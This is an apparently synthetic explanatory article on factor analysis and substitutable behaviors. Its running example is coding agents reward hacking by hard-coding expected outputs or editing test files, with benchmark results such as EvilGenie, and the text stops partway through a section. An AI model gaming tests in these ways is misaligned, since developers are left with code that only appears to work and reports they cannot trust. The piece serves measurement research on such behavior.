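# Substitutable behaviors and the measurement of goals: reflective factor models and formative alternatives

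## What does a factor model assume about the behaviors it is fitted to?

Substitutable behaviors serve the same goal, so an agent that uses one has less need of the others. This complicates a common way of measuring goals. Researchers can't observe the strength of a goal directly, so they record several behaviors that the goal should produce and look for what those behaviors have in common. The usual tool is factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many observed scores by a small number of unobserved quantities. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study intelligence. Since 2023 researchers have also applied it to large language models, at first to their abilities and by 2026 to their honesty, refusals and other behavior that matters for safety.

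Most of the terms used here come from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. An *indicator* is an observed score, such as how often a system shows a certain behavior. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity, such as the strength of a goal, that researchers infer from indicators. A *test battery* is a set of behavioral tests that evaluators give to the same AI systems and whose results they analyse together.

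### A coding agent with two ways to pass

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can read, write and run files, has to solve a programming problem and can see the tests that will grade its program. Suppose also that its goal is to make the tests pass, whether or not the program is right. Either of two behaviors is enough to achieve this goal: hard-coding the answers, by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or editing the test file so that any program passes.

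*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) turns this situation into a benchmark. It uses 154 hard problems from a public collection. For each problem, the agent gets a directory with the problem statement, a solution template, the test cases and the script that runs them, and it can view, edit and run these files. The benchmark treats hard-coding and tampering with the tests as separate categories of reward hacking, which is the pursuit of a high score at the expense of what the designer intended. On the 145 problems whose tests matched the problem statement, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded once and Anthropic's Claude Code three times, and neither changed the tests. Google's Gemini CLI never hard-coded but changed the testing script once. Five events are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show the form of the data that a factor analyst would receive, with a row for each agent and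 a column for each behavior.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) also detects test-file edits and hard-coding separately. It identifies an edit when a test file's cryptographic hash changes between the start and end of a run, and it counts code that special-cases known answers as hard-coding.

### Why evaluators look for one latent variable

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 AI systems on 37 behaviors, from sycophancy to long-running sabotage, and asked whether a single general factor explained the results, as general intelligence is supposed to explain scores on mental tests. If so, they say, evaluators could test a few behaviors as proxies for the rest, a system's general score might predict untested behaviors, and training on one behavior might carry over to others.

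Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a more skeptical motive for *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They were concerned that safety benchmarks duplicate one another, which makes an aggregate score hard to interpret without knowing what underlies it. In their data from eight benchmarks, a one-factor model fitted badly and a three-factor model fitted well. That a single latent variable explains the scores on a set of benchmarks is therefore a hypothesis, which the data can contradict.

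The hypothesis relies on a principle older than AI, that measures of the same thing should correlate with one another, and more strongly than with measures of other things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If both measure mathematical skill, a system that scores above average on one should score above average on the other. This is hard to dispute for abilities, since using a skill on one test does not stop a system from using it on the next. The principle needs more argument for goals, because one behavior can achieve a goal and remove the reason for another. For example, a coding agent that has already edited the test file gains nothing further by hard-coding the expected outputs.

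### The one-factor model

The simplest factor model has one latent variable, written η (eta). For each indicator i,

x_i = λ_i η + ε_i

Here x_i is an agent's score on the indicator minus the average score of all agents. The *loading* λ_i is how strongly the indicator depends on the latent variable, and the error ε_i is everything else that affects the score. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement*, write out the model for three indicators and state the conditions that the errors average zero and do not correlate with the latent variable or with each other.

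Those conditions fix how any two indicators vary together. Substituting the equation for each score and multiplying out gives

Cov(x_i, x_j) = λ_i λ_j Var(η) + λ_i Cov(η, ε_j) + λ_j Cov(ε_i, η) + Cov(ε_i, ε_j)

Every term that contains an error is zero by assumption, which leaves

Cov(x_i, x_j) = λ_i λ_j Var(η)

In a factor model, two indicators covary only because of the latent variable, and the size of their covariance depends only on their two loadings and the latent variable's variance.

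For an example with numbers, add a third behavior that Gabor and colleagues also recorded, the heuristic solution: a program that handles many of the test cases by a shortcut, such as always printing 0 for large inputs, without solving the problem in general. Imagine many agents, with every score and η itself scaled to have variance 1. Let the loadings be 0.8 for hard-coding, 0.7 for editing the test file and 0.5 for heuristic solutions. The model then implies these correlations:

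| Pair of indicators | Product of loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding and editing | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Hard-coding and heuristic solutions | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Editing and heuristic solutions | 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.35 |

An agent one standard deviation above the mean on η should, on average, be 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in hard-coding and 0.7 above it in editing, so agents that do more of one should tend to do more of the other.

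An analyst starts with the correlations and solves for the loadings. The squared loading for hard-coding is 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64, which recovers the loading of 0.8. Three indicators give three correlations and three unknown loadings, so the solution is usually exact and the fit is not evidence for the model. However, no set of loadings can reproduce the data if all three behaviors correlate negatively with one another, because the product of the three correlations would be negative and the model requires it to equal the square of the product of the loadings. A fourth indicator gives six correlations and only four loadings, so the model can then be tested by how well it fits.

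The equation also has a causal interpretation. In a *reflective model* such as this one, the latent variable causes its indicators, so a stronger goal produces more hard-coding and more editing. In a *formative model*, the indicators make up or cause the thing measured. The fit of a factor model cannot determine which interpretation is right. Kruasom (2026) points out in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that indicators that act directly on one another, or share a method of testing, can have much the same covariances as indicators with a common cause.

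### Local independence

The condition that errors do not correlate is the linear version of *local independence*, the more general assumption that the indicators are unrelated among agents with the same value of the latent variable. Agents whose η is exactly one standard deviation above average, for example, would still differ in how often they hard-code and how often they edit the test file, because their errors differ. But an agent that hard-codes more than the rest of this group would be neither more nor less likely to edit the test file. In the numerical example, the latent variable accounts for the entire observed correlation of 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7).

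Analysts can't check this directly because they can't observe η. They have to assess it from what they know about the behaviors and from the correlations that the fitted model leaves unexplained. If the same faulty judge scored two of the tests, its mistakes would push both scores in the same direction and leave a positive residual correlation. If doing one behavior removed the reason for doing the other, the residual correlation would be negative.

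### Cronbach's alpha

Many studies report a single number in support of the claim that their indicators belong together. Cronbach's alpha, named after the psychologist Lee Cronbach, compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the indicators that go into it. For k indicators with variances σ_i² and a total with variance σ_Y²,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσ_i² / σ_Y²)

When indicators covary positively, the variance of their total exceeds the sum of their separate variances, and alpha rises toward 1. In the example, the separate variances sum to 3 and the variance of the total is 3 + 2 × (0.56 + 0.40 + 0.35) = 5.62, so alpha is 0.70.

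Alpha is useful as a lower bound on reliability, the share of the variance in the total score that is not random measurement error, but it is a poor guide to whether one latent variable underlies the indicators. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, rewrite the formula so that the covariances enter only through their mean, and the mean does not show how they are distributed. If six indicators form two unrelated groups of three, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and zero between the groups, alpha is again 0.70, even though two separate latent variables produce the data.

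Alpha also grows with the length of the battery. Petrova and Burden report an alpha of 0.978 for their 37 behaviors and take it as a sign that the behaviors measure a common construct. But any 37 behaviors with the same mean correlation, 0.54, would have an alpha of about 0.98, whatever the pattern of the correlations. Even with a mean correlation of only 0.10, alpha would be 0.80.

### Why one latent variable rules out negative correlations

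Factor analysis arose from the *positive manifold*, a pattern in which all the indicators in a set correlate positively with one another. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. However, *g versus c* notes that many correlation matrices from intelligence tests contain low, zero and negative entries. It proposes being lenient about the items responsible and perhaps removing them from later versions of the test. This is reasonable if the items are badly made, but it assumes that the model is right.

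In the linear model, indicators correlate negatively when their loadings have opposite signs. Often the signs differ only because the indicators are scored in opposite directions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and it correlated at around −0.7 with two benchmarks that reward refusal. Scoring it by refusals instead would make those correlations positive. A negative correlation between hard-coding and editing can't be explained this way. More of either should mean a stronger goal, so reversing one of the scores would make it an indicator of *not* wanting the tests to pass.

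Once every indicator is scored so that it rises with the latent variable, negative correlations are impossible, and the straight-line equation is not needed to prove it. Three assumptions suffice:

- There is a single latent variable η, which places agents on one scale.
- The probability p_i(η) that an agent shows behavior i never falls as η rises. Psychometricians call p_i the response curve.
- Local independence holds.

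Let X_i be 1 if an agent shows behavior i and 0 if it does not. The covariance of two behaviors always splits into the average covariance among agents with equal η, plus the covariance of the two response curves:

Cov(X_i, X_j) = E[Cov(X_i, X_j | η)] + Cov(p_i(η), p_j(η))

Local independence makes the average covariance among equal agents zero. For the response curves, draw two agents at random, with latent values η and η′. Whichever agent has the higher value has a probability at least as high on *both* behaviors, so the product

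[p_i(η) − p_i(η′)] × [p_j(η) − p_j(η′)]

is never negative. Its average over all such pairs is twice the covariance of the response curves, which therefore cannot be negative either.

Suppose half of a group of agents care little about passing, and each hard-codes with probability 0.1 and edits with probability 0.1. The other half care a great deal, and each hard-codes with probability 0.6 and edits with probability 0.4. Within each half the two behaviors are independent. Across the whole group their covariance is 0.0375 and their correlation is about 0.18. The correlation is weak, but no choice of probabilities makes it negative as long as the agents who care more are at least as likely as the others to engage in each behavior.

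Rosenbaum (1984), in *Testing the Conditional Independence and Monotonicity Assumptions of Item Response Theory*, showed that the covariances must also be nonnegative within subgroups defined by the other indicators. For example, among agents that never submit heuristic solutions, hard-coding and editing still cannot correlate negatively if the model holds. Holland and Rosenbaum (1985), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models IRT*, extended the result beyond yes-or-no scores, named the property conditional association, and proposed it as a test of the whole class of models. The journal version appeared in 1986.

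A clearly negative correlation refutes every model in the class, whatever the shape of the response curves. In small samples, a slightly negative correlation may be sampling error, since with 24 systems the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.2. Nonnegative correlations do not establish a single latent variable. The six indicators in two unrelated groups, for example, have no negative correlations. Even if every pair of indicators correlates positively (a positive manifold), they need not have a common cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the sampling model of intelligence, in which any two tests correlate because each draws on many basic processes, some of which they share.

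A negative correlation also doesn't show which of the three assumptions is false. For hard-coding and editing, it is probably local independence, because among agents equally set on passing the tests, those that have already edited the test file have no reason to hard-code.

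## Why do behaviors that serve the same goal correlate weakly or negatively?

How much substitution lowers the correlation between hard-coding and editing the test file depends on how long evaluators watch the agents and how much the agents differ in the strength of their goal and the way they pursue it.

### Equifinality and substitution

Psychologists call it *equifinality* when different behaviors can lead to the same end. Kopetz (2007), in *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, finds the idea in the work of Kurt Lewin, a founder of social psychology. Lewin thought that an unmet goal creates a tension, which drives action until the person reaches the goal or gives it up. On this view, a goal specifies an end state but not how to reach it, and different behaviors can replace one another because each reduces the same tension.

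Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues (2002), in *A theory of goal-systems*, made equifinality part of a broader theory in which a person's goals and the behaviors that serve them form a network of linked ideas. A *means* to a goal is a behavior by which an agent can reach it. Etkin (2023), in *Variety among Means*, calls all the means to one goal that goal's equifinality set. A single means can also serve several goals. Cycling to work, for example, provides both transport and exercise.

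Some behaviors that serve the same goal are steps in one plan rather than *substitutes*, which reduce the need for one another. For example, a coding agent has to find the test file before it can edit it, so agents that search the directory more will usually edit the file more too.

### When one means is enough

A familiar example comes from research on coping, meaning what people do and think to manage stress. *A Critical Survey of Coping Instruments* (Schwarzer and Schwarzer, 1996) describes an early questionnaire by Billings and Moos (1981). Men and women from 194 families named a recent crisis and answered yes or no to 19 statements about how they had coped with it. Billings and Moos sorted the statements into three methods: active cognitive coping, active behavioral coping and avoidance.

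Suppose someone loses a job and feels better after a long talk with a friend. That person now has less need to go running or look for the bright side. On a questionnaire about these three responses, the person will answer yes once and no twice, even though all three serve the goal of feeling better and the person may have wanted very much to feel better. Someone who was never upset will answer no three times. The two people's answers differ on only one item, and which item that is depends on which response happened to work.

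Answers like these give a questionnaire low internal consistency, meaning that its items correlate weakly with one another. Researchers usually measure internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha. *Prediction of resilience based on parenting and coping strategies* reports alphas between 0.44 and 0.80 for the three subscales of the Billings and Moos questionnaire. In a subscale of six items, an alpha of 0.44 corresponds to a mean correlation between items of about 0.12.

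Some coping researchers don't count weak correlations between items against a scale. *Stress and Coping in Esports and the Influence of Mental Toughness* kept a subscale whose internal consistency fell short of the usual standard, on the grounds that such estimates have limited applicability to coping measures. This is a fair point if the items are substitutes, but badly worded items also correlate weakly, and a researcher cannot tell from an alpha of 0.44 which explanation is right.

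### Limited time and means preferences

An agent may also use one means and not another because it runs out of time. According to Kopetz, goal systems theory holds that resources spent on one goal are no longer available for other goals or means. If every agent spends the same total time on k behaviors, that total does not vary, so the entries of the behaviors' covariance matrix sum to zero. If the behaviors also have equal variances, their mean correlation is −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two behaviors and −0.25 for five.

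Limited time produces negative correlations between unrelated behaviors. A coding agent with a fixed number of steps that spends most of them on debugging has few left for documentation, whatever its goals. Negative correlations caused by substitution would remain even with extra time, because an agent that has already cheated to make its tests pass would not cheat again if it had a thousand steps left.

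Finally, agents may have *means preferences*, stable leanings toward some means over others. Schwarzer and Schwarzer describe a scale by Miller that separates two ways of dealing with a threat, monitoring (seeking information about it) and blunting (turning one's attention elsewhere). In one experiment, Miller announced an electric shock that never came. People who scored high on monitoring and low on blunting looked for information about the shock, while those with the opposite scores tended to distract themselves. Both groups were presumably trying to manage the same fear, but a researcher who counted only requests for information would have thought the second group had little fear.

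Sufficiency and preference have different effects in the long run. If one means is enough each time and agents have no preferences, each agent will eventually use every means, and the agents with the strongest goals will use each one most often. If agents have strong preferences, many will never use more than one.

### The covariance of two substitutes

A simple model shows how much these effects matter. In it, each coding agent faces n programming problems and can pass each one either by hard-coding or by editing the test file. On each problem, there is a probability g, the agent's *goal strength*, that it pursues the goal of passing by whatever means. When it does, it uses exactly one means, choosing means i with probability p_i. The p_i add up to 1 and, for now, are the same for all agents. N_i is the number of problems on which an agent uses means i.

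Take a group of agents with the same g. On one occasion, such an agent uses means i with probability g p_i and means j with probability g p_j, and it never uses both. The covariance on that occasion is the probability of both minus the product of the separate probabilities, or 0 − (g p_i)(g p_j). Occasions are independent once g is fixed, so their covariances add up:

Cov(N_i, N_j | g) = −n g² p_i p_j

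This is negative whenever g is positive, so local independence fails. The other two assumptions used to rule out negative correlations still hold, because g is a single latent variable and the probability of each behavior, g p_i, increases with g.

To get the covariance across all agents, add the covariance of their expected counts. An agent with goal strength g uses means i on n g p_i occasions on average, so the expected counts of two means have the covariance n² p_i p_j Var(g). The total is

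Cov(N_i, N_j) = n² p_i p_j Var(g) − n p_i p_j E(g²)

Since E(g²) equals Var(g) + E(g)², this simplifies to

Cov(N_i, N_j) = n p_i p_j [(n − 1) Var(g) − E(g)²]

Differences in goal strength raise the covariance, because agents with stronger goals use every means more. Exclusion lowers it, because an agent that uses one means on an occasion does not use the other. With a single occasion (n = 1), the Var(g) term disappears and the covariance is −p_i p_j E(g)², so the correlation is negative however much the agents differ in goal strength.

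### How the length of observation changes the sign

For actual numbers, let g be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives it a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, and let there be two equally likely means. The covariance is then n(n − 4)/48 and the variance of each count is n(n + 8)/48, so the correlation is

r = (n − 4) / (n + 8)

The table compares this with agents that use each means just as often but independently, so they sometimes use both on the same occasion. For these agents, the correlation is n/(n + 8).

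| Occasions observed | One means at a time | Independent use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

After one occasion, a quarter of the agents have hard-coded, a quarter have edited the test file, half have done neither and none has done both. The two behaviors therefore correlate negatively, and an analyst who saw only these results might conclude that they come from opposed tendencies. For the same agents, there would be no correlation after four occasions and a fairly strong positive one after twenty.

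Local independence fails even after a hundred occasions. Among agents with g = 0.5, the correlation between the two counts is −0.33 at every n. This correlation matters less as n grows because the covariance from exclusion grows in proportion to n, while the covariance from differences in goal strength grows in proportion to n².

The turning point depends on how much the agents differ. The covariance is zero when n = 1 + E(g)²/Var(g). If half the agents always pursue the goal and half never do, the turning point is n = 2, and a third occasion makes the correlation positive. If goal strengths are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the turning point is n = 76, so a group of similar agents can show negative correlations through a long series of tests.

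The correlation can be negative even if agents sometimes use both means. Suppose that agents pursuing the goal use both means with probability b and otherwise pick one at random. On a single occasion, with g spread evenly as before, the correlation is negative as long as b is below about 0.17. The derivation does require both means to be available to the agent on the same occasion. When every test starts afresh, whether they are depends on the design of the battery.

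### Short observation in research on infant attachment

Developmental psychologists argued about weak correlations of this sort in the 1970s. Many measured how strongly an infant was attached to its mother by counting how often the infant looked at her, touched her, approached her or cried, often in laboratory episodes of about three minutes. *Traits, Behavioral Systems, and Relationships* (Waters, 1981) recounts an influential critique by Masters and Wellman. In one set of data, 25 of 48 correlations between such behaviors were statistically significant, and many of those were between touching the mother and staying close to her, which almost have to correlate. In another set, 20 of 60 were significant. Masters and Wellman concluded that the data did not support attachment as a psychological trait or a central motive.

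Waters thought this went too far, partly because the psychiatrist John Bowlby had already pointed out that behaviors with the same function need not correlate and may even exclude each other. For example, an animal can respond to danger by fleeing or freezing, but it can't do both at once. An infant that stays in touch with its mother by calling to her across the room may have less reason to approach her.

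Another objection was that the episodes were too short. Waters treated each brief interval of observation as a test item and computed Cronbach's alpha for 30 infants to measure how reliable each behavior's count was. For episodes of three or four minutes, the median alphas were between 0.30 and 0.45. To reach an alpha of 0.9, observers would have needed to watch for 34 to 74 minutes for a typical behavior and more than 2,000 minutes for some.

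Unreliable counts weaken correlations in a different way from substitution. If two behaviors were perfectly correlated in the long run and each had a reliability of 0.40, the observed correlation would be about 0.40. Random error of this kind pulls a correlation toward zero but does not make it negative, as substitution can. In the table above, the correlations for independent use start low only because a single occasion is a poor sample of an agent's behavior. The correlations for one means at a time are lowered by the same sampling error and also because using one means excludes the others. The weak positive correlations in the attachment data could come from unreliable counts or from substitution, and Waters concluded only that nobody had yet given the trait hypothesis a fair test.

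### Why many substitutes look unrelated

With more than two means, the negative correlations are harder to see. Suppose that there are k equally likely means and that g is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a single occasion an agent uses any particular means with probability 1/(2k), and the correlation between any two is

r = −1 / (2k − 1)

The correlation is −0.33 with two means to the same goal, −0.20 with three, −0.11 with five and −0.05 with ten. With two means, 36 agents are enough to make the correlation about twice its standard error, but with ten means this takes about 1,400 agents. An evaluator with a few dozen AI systems and ten ways to cheat would see correlations scattered around zero and might reasonably conclude that the behaviors have nothing in common.

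Longer observation still raises the correlation, but it takes more occasions when there are more means to the goal. With k means and n occasions, the correlation is (n − 4)/(n − 4 + 6k), so it reaches 0.5 after 16 occasions with two means and after 64 with ten.

The Ways of Coping Questionnaire, which Schwarzer and Schwarzer call the standard in coping research, has eight scales, including seeking social support, distancing and planful problem solving. The scales correlate weakly with one another, and Schwarzer and Schwarzer take this to confirm that they are distinct, as intended. They may well be, but eight substitutes for the single goal of reducing stress could also correlate weakly, particularly since people answer about one stressful event. Schwarzer and Schwarzer also note that seeking support can serve several purposes, such as solving the problem, getting information or calming down,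 so it could replace a different response in each case.

The number of means may also vary with the strength of the goal. *How many roads lead to Rome?* (Kruglanski, Pierro and Sheveland, 2011) reports four studies of people's commitment to goals and to the means of reaching them. In some, participants listed their own means, and in others the researchers varied the number. People with more means were more committed to the goal and less committed to each means. Similarly, *Diluting Identity* reports that people identified less with any one social group when they had in mind several groups that served the same goal.

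The factor model also assumes that a behavior becomes steadily more likely as the goal behind it gets stronger. This may not hold if frequency of use follows the same pattern as commitment, though the two are not the same. For example, an agent with a goal strength of 0.4 and a single means would use it on 40 percent of occasions, while an agent with a goal strength of 0.8 and four equally likely means would use each on 20 percent. The second agent has the stronger goal but shows the first agent's behavior half as often.

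### What means preferences do to long observation

So far every agent has had the same shares p_i, so enough observation always produces a positive correlation. That no longer holds if agents have stable preferences. Let each agent have its own p_i, unrelated to its goal strength and drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1. Its parameters are the average share m_i of each means and a concentration α (not Cronbach's alpha). Nearly all agents use the average mix when α is large, and most rely on one means when it is small. With two equally likely means and α = 1, about 41 percent of agents use one of them for more than nine-tenths of their pursuits.

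With unlimited observation, a researcher would know each agent's rate of using means i exactly. That rate is g p_i. In a Dirichlet distribution the average of p_i p_j is m_i m_j α/(α + 1), which gives

Cov(g p_i, g p_j) = m_i m_j [E(g²) α/(α + 1) − E(g)²]

Writing E(g²) as Var(g) + E(g)² and rearranging shows that the covariance is positive only if

Var(g) / E(g)² > 1/α

Agents' differences in how much they want the goal have to outweigh their differences in how they pursue it. If g is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left side is 1/3, so α must exceed 3. The next table gives the correlations for two equally likely means.

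| Concentration α | 1 occasion | 4 occasions | 20 occasions | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong preferences) | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| 10 | −0.33 | −0.08 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| No preferences | −0.33 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

With only one occasion, preferences make no difference, because the analyst sees at most one choice from each agent and can't tell a habit from chance. When α = 1, the correlation stays at exactly −1/3 for any number of occasions. More data would only make the analyst more certain of a negative correlation between two behaviors that the same goal produces.

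The reason for the negative correlation changes as agents are observed for longer. On a single occasion, it comes entirely from exclusion, since choosing one behavior rules out the other, and this violates local independence. With unlimited observation, it comes entirely from agents' preferences. A single latent variable then can't place agents on one scale, because they differ both in how often they pursue the goal and in how they pursue it. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the correlation alone, but observing the same agents for longer would help.

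Only lasting preferences that differ between agents have this effect. Some preferences depend on what else a person has in mind. In one of Kopetz's studies, a subtle reminder of other goals led participants to choose fewer foods for lunch, limiting themselves to those that would save time. If such preferences change from one occasion to the next and are on average the same for everyone, they cancel out over a long series, and the correlation rises toward 1 as it does without preferences. Longer testing is therefore better at revealing a common goal when an agent's choice of means responds to the situation than when it is a habit.

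### Preening and nest building

The change of sign with longer observation also occurs in animals. Waters cites the ethologist Gerard Baerends for the finding that preening and nest building correlate negatively over short intervals, not at all over intermediate ones and positively over long ones. The correlation is negative over short intervals because a bird that is preening is not building. Over long intervals, both behaviors depend on the bird's reproductive state, so periods with more of one have more of the other.

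The formula gives the same pattern if intervals stand in for agents, moments within each interval for occasions, and the bird's reproductive state for goal strength. Waters attributes the zero correlation at intermediate interval lengths to the many functions of preening, which would weaken its connection to breeding. The formula can also produce a zero without those other functions, at the interval length where the negative effect of exclusion cancels the positive effect of the shared state.

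However, preening and nest building are not substitutes, because a finished nest does nothing for a bird's feathers. They exclude each other because a bird has limited time and can't easily do both at once. Baerends's observation supports the arithmetic of how exclusion and a common cause combine, but it also shows that the behaviors don't need a common goal. Any two activities that compete for time and become more frequent in the same season could produce the same three correlations.

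*Incubation and Nest-Building Behaviour of Black-Headed Gulls III* found that time on the territory, sitting in the nest, settling and a movement called sideways-building all varied together, at least partly because of a common cause, the passing of time before laying. But settling and sideways-building remained strongly correlated after the analysis removed the effects of all the other variables, and they tended to occur close together in time. Performing one did not make the other less likely, which it would have done if they were substitutes. They are more like two parts of one activity, such as a coding agent's searching for the test file and editing it.

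Differences in preferences between birds cannot affect a comparison between intervals in one bird's life. The same holds for agents. If we compare one agent with itself, at times when it has more or less reason to pursue a goal, its preferences among the means stay constant, and over long enough periods its use of all the means should rise and fall together. Comparing different agents mixes the strength of their goals with their preferences, and if those preferences are strong, the correlation won't become positive however long we observe the agents.

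## What goes wrong when a factor model is fitted to substitutes?

Researchers who fit a factor model to substitutes may drop valid items, read two substitutes as opposite ends of one trait, split a single goal into several factors, or conclude that the behaviors have no common goal. Which of these happens depends largely on the sign of the correlations. In the simple model of coding agents that use one means at a time, the covariance of any two means has the form

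Cov(N_i, N_j) = c p_i p_j

where c = n[(n − 1) Var(g) − E(g)²] is the same for every pair. It is negative when evaluators observe the agents briefly or the agents have similar goal strengths, and positive when observation is long enough and the agents differ enough.

### Three behaviors that all correlate negatively

No one-factor model fits three indicators that all correlate negatively. To prove it, multiply together the three covariances that the model implies:

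Cov(x_1, x_2) × Cov(x_1, x_3) × Cov(x_2, x_3) = (λ_1 λ_2 λ_3)² Var(η)³

The left side is negative when all three covariances are negative, but the right side cannot be, because it is a square times the cube of a variance. Reverse-scoring an indicator doesn't help, because it changes the sign of two covariances and leaves the product of all three unchanged. The same contradiction arises for any three substitutes for which c is negative, and for any larger set that includes them.

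With three equally likely means, a single occasion and goal strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, every correlation is −0.20. Solving for a squared loading gives (−0.20 × −0.20) / −0.20 = −0.20, but the square of a real number can't be negative. Factor-analysis software usually returns an answer anyway, by searching for the loadings that best fit the data. A least-squares fit that caps loadings at 1 gives one behavior a loading of 1 and the other two a loading of about −0.16.

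Psychometricians call a solution a Heywood case when it leaves an indicator with no error variance, and they treat it as a warning. An analyst who ignored the warning would take one behavior, say hard-coding, as the latent variable itself and the other two as signs of its absence. But the three behaviors are interchangeable in this example, so which one gets the loading of 1 depends only on sampling error. The poor fit is also easy to miss in a small sample. The solution implies a correlation of 0.03 between the other two behaviors, while the true value is −0.20, and with 24 AI systems that gap is about one standard error.

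### Two substitutes as opposite ends of one trait

If the battery has only two substitutes, a factor model can reproduce their negative correlation by giving them loadings of opposite sign. After one occasion, hard-coding and editing the test file correlate at −0.33, which fits loadings of 0.58 and −0.58. The factor then looks like a trait, with agents that hard-coded at one end, agents that edited the test file at the other and agents that did neither in the middle.

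The agents at both ends of the scale have stronger goals than those in the middle, with an average goal strength of 0.67 compared with 0.33. Position on the scale is uncorrelated with goal strength. If agents had stable preferences among means, the scale would at least measure those preferences. In this example they have none, so it only records which means each agent happened to pick.

Cronbach's alpha makes this mistake more tempting. A quarter of the agents hard-code and a quarter edit the test file, so each behavior has a variance of 3/16. No agent does both, so the total is 1 for half of the agents and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 1/4. This gives

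α = 2 × (1 − (3/8) / (1/4)) = −1

A negative alpha usually makes analysts suspect that someone scored an item backwards. Reversing the scoring of one of the two behaviors raises alpha to 0.50 but turns the total into the useless scale just described.

| Score after one occasion | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with goal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding alone | none | 0.33 |
| Hard-coding plus editing | −1.00 | 0.58 |
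| Hard-coding minus editing | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Hard-coding plus editing, if agents used them independently | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The sum with the lowest alpha is the best measure of the goal, better even than the sum of two behaviors that agents use equally often but independently. An agent's choice between the means raises one score exactly when it lowers the other, so the choice cancels out of the total. The total then reflects whether the agent pursued the goal by any means, which makes it a *function-level score*. Alpha is still a valid lower bound on the total's reliability, which is 0.33 (the square of 0.58), but a lower bound of −1 is uninformative.

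### Dropping valid items

Test developers commonly remove items that correlate poorly with the rest of a scale. Suppose the battery also records whether an agent searched the directory for the test file, and that agents search for it if and only if they go on to edit it. Searching and editing then correlate perfectly, and each correlates at −0.33 with hard-coding. Alpha is 0.27 for the three items but 1 without hard-coding, so hard-coding is the obvious item to remove.

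The shorter scale is perfectly consistent but a worse measure of the goal. Its correlation with goal strength is 0.33, down from 0.52 with all three items. Every agent that hard-codes now scores zero, the same as an agent that never cheats. Dropping the search item instead would have raised the correlation to 0.58 but lowered alpha to −1.

Choosing items by their correlations therefore favors steps in one plan over substitutes for that plan. The infant attachment data probably contain an example. Waters reports a median correlation of 0.83 between touching the mother and seeking to be near her. A scale developer who chose items this way would keep these two behaviors and might well drop calling to her from across the room.

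Petter, Rai and Straub (2012), in *The Critical Importance of Construct Measurement Specification*, warn that removing items in this way changes what a scale measures. They discuss a study in which Diamantopoulos and Siguaw developed two scales for the same concept, one by reflective and one by formative standards. The two scales explained similar amounts of variance in an outcome but led to different conclusions about what mattered for it. A scale can therefore predict well even after its developer has removed valid items. Some items that correlate poorly are bad, however, and a developer has to examine each item's content to tell which.

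### One goal split into several factors

Many analysts use principal component analysis to decide how many factors to extract. This method finds the weighted sums of the indicators, called components, that account for the most variance. A common rule is to keep every component whose variance, called its eigenvalue, is greater than 1, the variance of a single standardized indicator.

When k equally likely means are observed on one occasion and goal strengths are again spread evenly, the plain sum of the indicators is one component, with an eigenvalue of k/(2k − 1). The other k − 1 components each have an eigenvalue of 2k/(2k − 1), twice as large. With four means, three components have eigenvalues of 1.14 and the sum has an eigenvalue of 0.57, so the analyst keeps the three and discards the sum.

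The rule discards the only component that contains information about the goal. The three large components it keeps contrast some means with others, such as hard-coding with editing, and are uncorrelated with goal strength.

Stable preferences for one means over the other produce a more convincing split. In a hypothetical set of six programming problems, both means are always available, but evaluators check three problems only for hard-coding and the other three only for editing. The agents have the strong preferences described earlier (α = 1 in the Dirichlet distribution). Scores then correlate at 0.33 between problems checked for the same behavior and at −0.11 between problems checked for different behaviors.

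A model with two factors, one for each behavior, fits these correlations exactly. The factors correlate at −0.33, so an analyst would probably report two distinct and slightly opposed tendencies. That accurately describes what agents do, because some mostly hard-code and others mostly edit. But an analyst who inferred two goals would be wrong. In this example the sum of the two factors is proportional to goal strength, so together they measure a single goal perfectly.

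Looking for a more general factor behind several correlated ones, as intelligence researchers and other analysts often do, doesn't work here. A general factor behind hard-coding and editing would need loadings of opposite sign, so it would again measure preference between the two. When three or more behaviors have factors that all correlate negatively with one another, no general factor fits, because the earlier proof also applies to factors.

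### Why the vanishing-tetrad test misses substitution

Factor analysts have a test for whether a set of indicators could have a single common cause. Bollen and Ting (1998), in *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads*, define a tetrad as a difference between products of pairs of covariances among four variables. Writing σ_ij for the covariance of indicators i and j, one such tetrad is

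σ_12 σ_34 − σ_13 σ_24

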